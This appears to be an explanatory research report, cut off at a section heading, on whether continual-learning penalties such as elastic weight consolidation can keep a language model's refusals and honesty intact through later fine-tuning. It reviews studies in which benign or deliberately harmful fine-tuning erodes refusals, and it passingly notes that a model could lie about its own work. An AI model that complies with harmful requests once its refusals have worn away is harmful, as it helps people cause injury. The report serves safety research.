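# Can importance-weighted regularization from continual learning protect a model's values as well as its skills?

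## Background: how further training erodes what a model has learned

Continual learning studies how to train a neural network on a sequence of tasks without losing what it learned earlier. One family of methods adds a penalty during training that is larger for changes to parameters that mattered for earlier learning. Researchers designed these penalties to preserve skills, such as sorting images into classes. People who build language models also want to preserve values. For example, a chatbot should still tell the truth and refuse to help with a poisoning after a customer has trained it further on tax law. The question is whether these penalties can preserve values as well as skills.

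Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with three billion parameters, on 2,000 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems. Its accuracy on such problems rose from 58.2% to 68.4%. Although the training problems had nothing to do with safety, the share of 420 harmful prompts that the model refused fell from 95.5% to 81.0%. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts also fell, from 19.8% to 7.3%. The gap between the two refusal rates narrowed only from 75.7 to 73.7 percentage points, so the model mostly became more willing to comply with requests of either kind, and only slightly worse at telling them apart.

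### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and simple nonlinear functions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A language model has billions of weights, which together determine the probability it assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the training examples. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, showing how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Each training step uses the gradient to move the weights a little in a direction that should lower the loss. The learning rate controls the size of that move, and the batch size is the number of examples used in each step.

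Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model with a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the usual version as a search for the change Δθ to the existing weights θ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is a user's message, $s_i$ the standing instructions that come before it, and $a_i$ the response the model should learn to give. The sum includes only the new examples. Suppose two updates Δθ make the maths answers more likely by the same amount, but one preserves the model's refusals and the other removes them. Both have the same loss, and no term in the formula favours the one that preserves refusals.

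Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer parameters. It freezes the original weights and adds to a weight matrix $W$ the product $BA$ of two thin trainable matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Freezing the original weights does not guarantee that the model keeps its old behaviour, because the model computes with $W + BA$, and even a small $BA$ can change that behaviour considerably.

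### Catastrophic forgetting

When a network is trained on task A and then on task B alone, its performance on A often collapses, which is called catastrophic forgetting. As the formula above shows, this happens because both tasks use the same weights and the loss for B has no term for A. *A continual learning survey* (2019) sorts the remedies into three families.

Replay mixes stored examples of A into the training on B. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes it as perhaps the most widely used approach and notes that a fairly small store can be enough, since keeping something already learned is usually easier than learning something new. Regularization adds a penalty to the loss for B. The best-known importance-weighted penalties, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses, differ mainly in how they score a weight's importance.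 Once the scores exist, training needs no old examples, which is useful when a company doesn't want to share its safety data with whoever does the fine-tuning. Parameter isolation gives each task its own weights, so training on B doesn't overwrite A's. This is a poor fit for safety because a harmful request can turn up in the middle of a maths lesson, when the model may not be using the weights that learned to refuse.

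*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to language models. Task A is safety training, and task B is whatever data a customer uploads to a fine-tuning service. This treats refusing as one more task a network can learn and forget, a convenient assumption that may or may not be right.

### How developers train refusal and honesty

A model trained only on web text will continue almost any prompt. Developers teach it to refuse in two main ways. Instruction tuning applies the fine-tuning loss to requests paired with good answers, and the good answer to a harmful request is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the chat model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

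Research versions of this training use small datasets. Alssum and colleagues used 5,000 harmful prompts paired with detailed refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that merely look harmful, so that the model would learn to tell the two apart. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write refusals to about 10,000 toxic prompts. Commercial developers use far more data and continue to patch their models.

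There is no similarly compact way to train honesty. Raters can prefer accurate answers, and developers can write examples in which the model admits that it does not know, but raters can only reward what looks true to them. Models therefore tend to learn honesty together with helpfulness and general knowledge, which makes it harder to measure afterwards.

### What the usual measures catch and miss

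The standard safety measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers. The requests come from public lists such as AdvBench and HarmBench, or from HEx-PHI. Qi and colleagues wrote HEx-PHI's 330 requests, which cover 11 categories taken from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI.

Papers differ in how they decide what counts as an answer. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, search for stock refusal phrases and also have a second language model grade each response for harm. Heimann and Jacob rejected the phrase search because fine-tuning changes a model's style, and the search misses refusals in an unfamiliar style. An ASR from phrase matching can therefore rise when the model still refuses but words its refusals differently. Thresholds also differ. Qi and colleagues count a response as harmful only if the judge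 gives it the top score of five, so an ASR of 16% may not mean the same amount of harm in two papers.

ASR also doesn't show why a score is low. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect zero, and one too damaged to write a coherent reply scores close to zero. Qi and colleagues suspected something like this damage when longer training did not increase harm further. Careful studies therefore also report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones ("how do I kill a Python process?"). XSTest has 250 such prompts and OR-Bench has many thousands. But a model can score well on over-refusal by answering everything, including harmful requests. After Alssum and colleagues trained a model on maths problems mixed with harmful examples, it refused only 1.3% of the harmless lookalikes but answered 76.7% of the harmful requests.

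The usual test for honesty is TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which many people hold false beliefs. It cannot distinguish a model that does not know the answer from one that knows it but says something else, and a model could pass it and still lie about its own work. Researchers also disagree about what it measures. Kim and colleagues list it under utility, as factual accuracy, whereas *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports it under the preservation of alignment. If TruthfulQA is mostly a test of knowledge, a penalty that keeps the score up has protected a skill rather than a value.

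All these measurements are unreliable after fine-tuning, so a difference of a few points between methods is weak evidence that one is better. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety results varied surprisingly with seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that conclusions can also change with the choice of benchmark and judge.

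### Harmless data, weaker refusal

The erosion is much larger than a few points. Qi and colleagues were the first to show this clearly, in 2023. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, for a single pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that drew a maximally harmful reply rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's own service, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Deliberately training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples had a far larger effect, raising the share from 1.8% to 88.8%, but people who train on Alpaca mean no harm and have no reason to check whether their model has become less safe.

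Qi and colleagues offered two explanations for why refusal weakens and did not choose between them. One is catastrophic forgetting, and the other is a tension between being helpful and being harmless, in which training on thousands of readily answered requests teaches the model to answer requests. The difference matters for any penalty on weight changes. If the cause is forgetting, the damage to refusal is incidental, and the penalty only needs to keep the update away from the weights that refusal depends on. If the two aims conflict, the new data trains the model directly against refusal, and a penalty strong enough to preserve refusal may also block some of what the customer wanted the model to learn.

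More recent work finds the effect in many places, with wildly different sizes. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca and tracked both ASR on HEx-PHI and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Training on Alpaca | ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
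| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The second row is striking because the run took only 25 training steps, or five passes over 100 examples in batches of 20. But that run also damaged the model generally, lowering its MMLU score by 14 points. The last row is better evidence that refusal is more fragile than knowledge, because MMLU fell by about three points while ASR rose by nearly 39.

Extra safety training beforehand gave only limited protection. After Guo and colleagues had added their 10,000 refusals, the same 100 examples still raised ASR from 0% to 59.6%. Ten safety examples afterwards were enough to bring it back to zero, which suggests that the model had not forgotten its safety training in the ordinary sense. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports similar evidence from models that take speech as input. Fine-tuning suppressed refusal, but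 the models' internal detection of harmful requests survived.

How much safety a model loses depends heavily on the training task. When Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned their safety-trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA, ASR was 66.0% after GSM8K, 46.4% after Python programming and only 6.2% after classifying film reviews as positive or negative. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports that ASR rose from 4.5% to 14% after training on medical data and to 81% after training on financial data. The same task can also affect models differently. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses from LoRA training on GSM8K in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Heimann and Jacob's tests, however, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% of harmful prompts after GSM8K, but only 49.6% after Alpaca.

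Kim and colleagues think much of the damage comes from bad training practice. By adjusting the learning rate, batch size and related settings, they cut the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on Dolly, another general instruction set, from 16.0% to 4.6%, with no loss of usefulness. This is a fair objection to the most dramatic figures, and any special penalty ought to do better than well-chosen settings alone. But those settings don't fully solve the problem. Two newer models, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3, still had ASRs of 13.3% and 18.3% on AdvBench with the best settings Kim and colleagues found. It is unclear how far any of this applies to the largest current models, because Guo and colleagues tested nothing above eight billion parameters and GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023.

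### Similarity between old and new data

Part of the variation between tasks may come from the data that first taught the model to refuse. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that safety training wears off fastest when the later data resembles it. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers trained their own safe models from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 2. To measure resemblance, they ran each safety example and each example of the later task through a model and compared the internal states at the last token by cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. They then taught one model to refuse using the 5,000 (or 1,000) safety examples most similar to the later task, another using the least similar, and a third using a random sample. The later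 task was either Alpaca or SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries.

Without added defences, the high-similarity model ended up more harmful than the low-similarity one in all eight comparisons on harmless data, by 3 to 10 points. Part of the gap between the 13-billion models existed before the later training, when the high-similarity ones were already more harmful (16.7% against 10.3% on average, with 5,000 safety examples). The 7-billion pairs began level and finished 3 to 7 points apart. On Alpaca, the random draw did worse than the high-similarity selection in three cases out of four, so greater similarity did not always mean more damage. The amount of safety data mattered at least as much as similarity. For the smaller model on Alpaca, using all 7,700 examples left 32.3% of replies harmful, against 39.7% for the best 5,000.

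If the similarity account is right, protecting refusals with a penalty on weights is hardest when the new task draws on the same internal states as the refusals, because the weights the penalty should hold fixed are then the ones that most need to change for the task. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists similarity as one of several explanations; another is that safe models sit in a "safe basin" of weight space and fine-tuning pushes them out. Kim and colleagues also have a result that counts against the similarity account. Of their three training sets, ORCA was the most similar to a public safety set, yet it did almost no harm, with an ASR of 0.2% or less. But their similarity scores were all tiny, and they measured similarity to that public set, whereas Hsiung and colleagues used the data that had taught the model to refuse, so the two findings may not be about the same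 thing.

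## How importance-weighted penalties work

EWC, synaptic intelligence (SI) and memory aware synapses (MAS) all add the same kind of term to the loss of the new task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

The anchor $\theta^*$ is the set of weights the network had before further training. $\Omega_i$ is the importance of weight $i$, an estimate of how much changing it would harm something the model already does. λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* and compared the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. The pull is zero at the anchor and grows with distance, so the penalty does not affect the first step of training.

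The method relies on there being a solution to both the old and new tasks near the old weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought this likely because a large network can perform equally well with many different weight settings, so one that also solves the new task is probably nearby. The main overhead is memory, because training has to store two extra numbers per weight, the anchor and the importance. For a model with eight billion weights, these take about 32 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

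### Deriving elastic weight consolidation

The derivation treats training as inference. Instead of looking for the weights with the lowest loss, it looks for the most probable weights given the data. If the old data and the new data are independent given the weights, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}, D_{\text{new}}) = \log p(D_{\text{new}} \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}) + \text{constant}$$

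The term $\log p(D_{\text{new}} \mid \theta)$ is the new task's loss with its sign reversed. Everything the old data can contribute is in $\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}})$, the log of the posterior after the old task. If we knew that function, we would no longer need the old data.

Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, so EWC approximates it near the anchor. The anchor is where old training ended, and the derivation assumes that this is a peak of the posterior. At a peak the slope is zero, so the leading term that remains is quadratic:

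$$\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{old}}) \approx \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top} H\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

This is the logarithm of a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the anchor. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the old loss curves upward in each direction. The bell is narrow in directions where a small change to the weights greatly increases the old loss, and wide in directions where the old task hardly constrains them.

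EWC then replaces $H$ with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give three reasons. Near a minimum of the loss the two matrices are equivalent, the Fisher needs only first derivatives, and it is never negative in any direction, so the penalty can't reward the network for leaving the anchor. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to store, and EWC keeps only the diagonal:

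$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta=\theta^*}$$

Here $x$ is an input from the protected examples and $y$ an output that the model might produce. Dropping the rest of the matrix and reversing the sign turns the log posterior into the EWC loss:

$$L_{\text{EWC}}(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

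Strict Bayesian reasoning would fix λ, since more old data makes the bell narrower. In practice people tune it by trial.

When a third task follows, one penalty can cover both earlier tasks, because the sum of two quadratic penalties is also quadratic. A common version adds up the importances and moves the anchor to the latest weights. This saves memory, but the penalty in each new round of training then also protects any drift from the previous round. That drift could accumulate in a chat model that its owner fine-tunes every month.

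### The penalty as a limit on changed outputs

The Bayesian argument fits chat models badly because it assumes the model is at a minimum of a loss that the next user can compute. After instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, a released model may not be at such a minimum. A different argument leads to the same formula without that assumption.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are equal. Let δ be the change in the weights, $\theta-\theta^*$. For a given input, the divergence between the old and new outputs is

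$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\theta^*} \,\|\, p_{\theta^*+\delta}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}}\left[\log p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\theta^*+\delta}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Expand the second logarithm in powers of δ. The linear term averages to zero, because the probabilities of all outputs must still sum to one after the change. Averaging the quadratic term over the protected inputs leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta$$

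*Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) lists this relation among the key properties of the Fisher matrix. With the full matrix, the EWC penalty is λ times an estimate of how much the model's outputs have changed on the protected examples. The correct answers do not appear in the penalty. It discourages changes in how the model answers such inputs, including its mistakes, whether they are algebra problems or requests for poisons.

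The estimate is accurate only near the anchor. Suppose a model has a single weight, equal to the log-odds that it refuses a harmful request, and it refuses 90% of the time. The Fisher information is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If training lowers the refusal rate to 10%, the quadratic formula gives a divergence of 0.87, while the true value is 1.76. The penalty therefore underestimates this large change by about half, even though the one weight completely controls the behaviour.

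### A two-weight example

Suppose a network has two weights and anchor (1, 1). The new task has loss $\tfrac{1}{2}|\theta-(3,3)|^2$, which alone would pull both weights to 3. The old task depends heavily on weight 1 and hardly at all on weight 2, with a Fisher diagonal of (4, 0.01). Let the old-task loss be the rise above its value at the anchor, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}F\delta$, and let λ = 1.

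Without a penalty the weights go to (3, 3), and the old-task loss rises to 8.02. With EWC each weight settles at an average of its old value and the value the new task prefers, weighted by the strength of each pull:

$$\theta_1 = \frac{3 + 4 \times 1}{1+4} = 1.40 \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{3 + 0.01 \times 1}{1+0.01} \approx 2.98$$

The old-task loss is now 0.34 and the new-task loss 1.28. A uniform penalty of the same average strength, 2.005 on each weight, stops both weights at about 1.67. Because it doesn't account for which weight matters, it gives higher losses on both tasks, 0.89 on the old one and 1.78 on the new one.

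Now rotate the Fisher matrix by 45 degrees. The old task is exactly as sensitive as before, but its sensitive direction is now an equal increase in both weights:

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 2.005 & 1.995 \\ 1.995 & 2.005 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both diagonal entries are 2.005, so EWC turns into the uniform penalty and has no information left about what to protect.

| Fisher matrix | Penalty | Final weights | Old-task loss | New-task loss |
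|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the weights | Diagonal (EWC) | (1.40, 2.98) | 0.34 | 1.28 |
| Aligned with the weights | Uniform | (1.67, 1.67) | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | Diagonal (now uniform) | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.77 | 1.78 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | Full matrix | (1.40, 1.40) | 0.64 | 2.56 |

The full matrix cuts the old-task loss from 1.77 to 0.64 but raises the new-task loss, because learning the new task here requires moving the weights in exactly the direction that must stay fixed to preserve the old one. Roughly doubling λ would bring the diagonal penalty to the same point, (1.40, 1.40), but would also restrict harmless changes more. If a different new task moved the weights in a harmless direction, towards (3, −1), the full matrix would let them go almost all the way. The diagonal penalty would stop them a third of the way there at λ = 1, and a fifth of the way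 at the doubled strength, with almost no benefit to the old task.

### The limits of a diagonal score

In the rotated case, the error grows with the number of weights involved. Suppose the old behaviour depends on one direction in weight space, spread evenly over $n$ weights. Each diagonal entry then holds only $1/n$ of the sensitivity, so the diagonal penalty for moving along that direction is $n$ times too small. A larger λ can correct this, but it makes every other direction equally stiff, including those that must change for the new task. A diagonal score therefore works well when a behaviour depends on particular weights, but badly when it depends on a combination of many weights that each matter little alone.

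Kirkpatrick and colleagues found signs of a related problem in their own network. They trained an agent on one Atari game, Breakout, then added random noise to its weights. Noise that mostly avoided weights with high Fisher scores lowered the agent's game score less than the same amount of noise spread evenly, so the Fisher scores were informative. They then restricted the noise to changes that should have had no effect according to the Fisher information. The game score fell about as much as it had with the noise that favoured weights with low Fisher scores. They concluded that the method is overconfident that certain weights are unimportant, and called this probably its chief limitation.

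One fix is to keep more of the matrix. The full version would have about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries for eight billion weights, so researchers look for smaller alternatives. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) lists several. Ritter and colleagues keep blocks of the matrix around the diagonal, Yin and colleagues use the full matrix of second derivatives for small networks, and Liu and colleagues rotate the network's coordinates so that the latest Fisher matrix becomes closer to diagonal. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a matrix with a single sensitive direction and finds this a good approximation for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. A rank-1 matrix needs only one number per weight, as the diagonal does, and it would handle the rotated example above almost perfectly. Whether it would suit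 a language model's refusals depends on how many directions they are sensitive to.

### True and empirical Fisher

The formula for $F_i$ has a detail that many implementations get wrong, or at least change without telling the reader. The outputs $y$ should come from the model's own probabilities. That is the true Fisher. The empirical Fisher uses the label in the data instead:

$$F_i^{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} \left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

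The true and empirical Fisher can differ widely, as the one-weight refusal model shows. If the model refuses with probability $p$ and every label in the data is a refusal, the true Fisher is $p(1-p)$ and the empirical Fisher is $(1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.9$ they are 0.09 and 0.01. At $p = 0.1$, where the model usually complies despite the refusal labels, they are 0.09 and 0.81. The empirical version thus gives the most importance to examples the model gets wrong, which is odd for a method meant to preserve what the model does well. Both versions also shrink towards zero as the model becomes certain of the labelled answer. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) attributes much of EWC's weak performance to this effect.

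People use the empirical Fisher because it takes little computation. An exact calculation needs a separate gradient for every possible output, which is easy with ten image classes, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Drawing one output at random from the model avoids most of that computation and gives an estimate that is still correct on average. Researchers in optimisation have warned against relying on the usual defence of the empirical Fisher, which is that a well-trained model's probabilities are close to the data, so the empirical and exact versions should behave alike.

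van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of doing the calculation. One is a shortcut in two popular code libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, which add up the gradients of a whole batch and square the total, instead of squaring each gradient first. Gradients with opposite signs then cancel, and a weight that matters in different ways to different examples can look unimportant. The harder test split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each. Each figure is the average final accuracy over 30 runs, with the best λ for that method:

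| How the Fisher was computed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact, all training images | 84.9% |
| Exact, 500 images | 84.6% |
| One label sampled from the model per image | 83.8% |
| Empirical | 83.3% |
| Empirical, squared by batch | 83.4% |
| No penalty | 69.5% |

Van de Ven recommends the exact version, computed on fewer examples if time is short. Its advantage is real but small compared with the gain from using any penalty. The order of the middle rows means little because each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points. On the easier Split MNIST, which uses handwritten digits, all five methods reached about 99%, versus 85.4% without a penalty.

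The effect on λ was much larger. On Split MNIST, the best λ for the batch shortcut was orders of magnitude higher than for the exact Fisher. A researcher who copies λ from another paper but computes the Fisher differently may therefore be running EWC with almost no penalty, or with one so strong that the weights can hardly change. When a paper reports that EWC failed as a baseline, a badly chosen λ may be the reason, particularly if the paper gives neither its Fisher formula nor the range of λ it tried.

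### Synaptic intelligence

SI measures importance while the network is learning the old task instead of afterwards. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, start from the fact that each small step of training changes the loss by roughly the sum, over all weights, of gradient times movement. Adding up weight $i$'s share over the whole of training gives its contribution to the fall in the loss:

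$$\omega_i = -\int \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}\,dt \;\approx\; -\sum_t g_i(t)\,\Delta\theta_i(t)$$

The importance divides this by the square of the total distance that the weight moved, $\Delta_i$, plus a small constant ξ that prevents division by zero:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{\Delta_i^2 + \xi}$$

SI divides a weight's contribution to the fall in loss by the squared distance the weight moved, which gives the strength of its penalty. Suppose the old loss is a parabola with curvature $h$, and training moves the weight a distance $\Delta$ to the bottom. The loss falls by $\tfrac{1}{2}h\Delta^2$, and dividing by $\Delta^2$ leaves $\tfrac{1}{2}h$, the coefficient that gives a quadratic penalty centered on the anchor the same shape as the old loss. For several old tasks, SI adds up the weight's scores.

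SI adds almost no computation, because training already produces the gradients and weight changes it uses. But it has to run during the training that created the behaviour. Someone who downloads a finished chat model has the weights but no record of how training changed them. Starting SI from a pretrained network doesn't fully solve this, because a weight that was already useful may barely move and so get a low score.

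### Memory aware synapses

Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, drop the loss altogether. They feed in examples, take the network's output vector $f(x;\theta)$, and measure how sensitive its squared length is to each weight:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\, \lVert f(x_k;\theta)\rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

MAS needs no labels or training history, so it works on a finished model with any inputs that resemble those the model will receive. Using the squared length of the output vector is a shortcut that requires a single gradient instead of one per output. In two image experiments, accuracy on the old task fell by 0.50 points with the shortcut and 0.51 with the full calculation. However, Liu and Chang point out that if the output is the network's raw scores before they become probabilities, a class with a very negative score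 makes the vector long, and MAS then protects weights that hardly affect any actual answer.

Because MAS needs only inputs, Aljundi and colleagues could measure importance on just part of an old task. They trained a network on eight image tasks in sequence, beginning with flowers, and computed importance from a single kind of flower. Accuracy on that flower fell by 2%, compared with 8% for the whole flower set. Accuracy on the last task reached 84%, compared with 69% when importance covered everything, because more of the network was free to change. In another experiment, they split an old task into two random halves, and the choice of half mattered less. Average precision on one half was 0.472 when they measured importance on that half and 0.451 when they used the other. Protection seems to extend to examples that resemble the measured ones and to weaken for those that do not.

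### How the three scores are related

EWC, SI and MAS start from different ideas, but Benzing argues that in practice they measure nearly the same thing. The importance scores from SI and MAS are both close to the square root of the Fisher diagonal. If one weight affects the outputs ten times as strongly as another, EWC scores it as a hundred times as important, while SI and MAS score it as about ten times as important.

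MAS is closely related to the square root of the Fisher. When a network is confident, one class dominates its output, and the sensitivity of the output's squared length is roughly proportional to the average size of the gradient. The Fisher averages the square of the gradient. For gradients with a common bell-shaped distribution around zero, the average size is proportional to the square root of the average square. On standard image tasks, Benzing measured correlations of about 0.9 to 1 between MAS and the square root of the Fisher.

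Noise in the gradients inflates SI's importance scores. Training estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, so the estimate is the true gradient $g$ plus noise $\sigma$. SI uses the same batch to estimate the gradient and to make the update. With the simplest optimiser, and ignoring signs and the learning rate, it therefore multiplies $(g+\sigma)$ by itself when it should multiply $g$ by $(g+\sigma)$. On average, this adds the variance of the noise to the result. Benzing found that the added part was five to six times as large as the quantity SI was meant to measure.

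Removing this error made SI worse. On CIFAR its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 72.5%, while a version that kept only the error scored 75.1%. Zenke and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient. SI sums gradient times update, so each term is roughly the squared gradient over $\sqrt{v}$, and the sum is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{v}$. Since $v$ is a rough estimate of the Fisher diagonal, SI works largely because it estimates the Fisher by accident. If Benzing's explanation is right, SI should also do worse with large batches, which have less noise, and it did. With 2,048 images per batch, its accuracy on CIFAR dropped to 70.0%, while a method that used $\sqrt{v}$ directly stayed at 74.4%. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) similarly saves computation in EWC by replacing the Fisher with the squared-gradient average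 that Adam already stores, which did slightly better than the Fisher in all three of the paper's continual-learning tests.

If Benzing is right, testing EWC, SI and MAS on refusals is close to testing one idea three times, and all three are likely to miss whatever the Fisher diagonal misses. But the evidence comes from small image classifiers, and in Liu and Chang's harder image tests, MAS usually beat EWC by a wide margin. They used PyCIL, one of the libraries that square gradients by batch, so part of that margin may come from how PyCIL computes the Fisher.

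### What the original experiments showed

The early experiments tested only skills, and small ones by current standards. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, then made each new task by scrambling the pixels of every image in a different fixed way. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier versions. With a uniform penalty, it remembered the first version but couldn't learn the next one properly. With EWC, it did both, and its error rate grew only modestly as tasks accumulated. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in a paper with the same title, added rotated digits, and again found that the network forgot much less but learned new tasks slightly less well.

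Kirkpatrick and colleagues also compared the tasks' Fisher matrices to check whether the tasks used different weights. When two scrambles were very different, the tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output, so EWC did not simply give each task its own part of the network.

In their more ambitious Atari experiment, one agent played ten games in random order, returning to each several times. Reaching human level at a game scored 1, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the total remained below 1 because the agent never stayed good at more than one game. With EWC, it learned several, though it scored lower than ten separate agents. Besides EWC, the agent had help from a module that recognised which game it was playing, a few weights reserved for each game, and a store of recent play for each game.

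The SI and MAS experiments support the same conclusion. When Zenke and colleagues trained a network on five pairs of digits in sequence, accuracy on the first two pairs fell to chance without SI and declined only slightly with it. On scrambled digits, SI performed about as well as EWC. Aljundi and colleagues trained a pretrained image network on flowers and then on species of birds. Accuracy on flowers fell by 13.2 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.6 with EWC, 2.9 with SI and 0.7 with MAS. All three penalties lowered accuracy on birds by around three points. When the network learned indoor scenes and then birds, EWC reduced forgetting more than MAS did.

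Many of these tests are easier than the problem a chat model faces, because the network is told which task it is doing and a chat model is not. In the flower and bird experiments, each task had its own output layer, and the researchers specified which one to use. *Fishers for Free?* uses only this setting because earlier work had found that EWC performs poorly when the network must infer the task. The scrambled digits are an exception, since all the versions share one output layer.

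### Elastic weight consolidation in language models

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied EWC to every weight of Gemma2-2B, Google's two-billion-parameter chat model, while training it to predict Lithuanian web text. They measured importance with the empirical Fisher on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and tried six values of λ from 0 to 10¹².

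Without the penalty, the model's average score on seven English tests dropped sharply. With EWC, it kept its performance on all seven and did better on the Lithuanian versions of five. At the largest λ, its scores were almost the same as the original model's, which suggests that it had hardly changed. The Lithuanian text contained little or no mathematics, and without EWC the model lost its ability to solve the school maths problems in GSM8K. It kept that ability once λ exceeded about a million. The importance scores came from MMLU, so EWC also protected performance on questions very different from those used to calculate the scores.

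Scores on TruthfulQA, another of the seven tests, also held up, though it may mostly measure knowledge. Šliogeris and colleagues did not compare EWC with a uniform penalty or any other method, so some of the benefit may come simply from keeping the weights close to the anchor.

Wang, Zhang and Zheng (2025) report a less encouraging result in *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models*. They trained Llama3-8B on a sequence of eight tasks, ranging from finance to German text, and tested whether it could still write short programs. In three task orders, it solved 0%, 0% and 2.4% of the problems with EWC, and 0%, 0.6% and 0% with plain fine-tuning of all weights. With LoRA and no penalty, it solved 27% to 30%. They trained Qwen3-14B for one pass per task instead of five, and it could still program with or without EWC, which made no clear difference.

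These results do not necessarily contradict the Lithuanian ones. Šliogeris and colleagues used a broad knowledge test as their protected examples and searched a very wide range of λ. In a sequence of tasks, researchers usually measure importance on the tasks already learned, and a penalty built that way would protect programming only by chance. A λ too small for the chosen Fisher calculation would also make EWC perform like plain fine-tuning. But the method itself may equally be at fault, because programming could depend on the kind of spread-out combination of weights that a diagonal score underestimates.

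## What separates a value from a skill, and the argument that protection carries over

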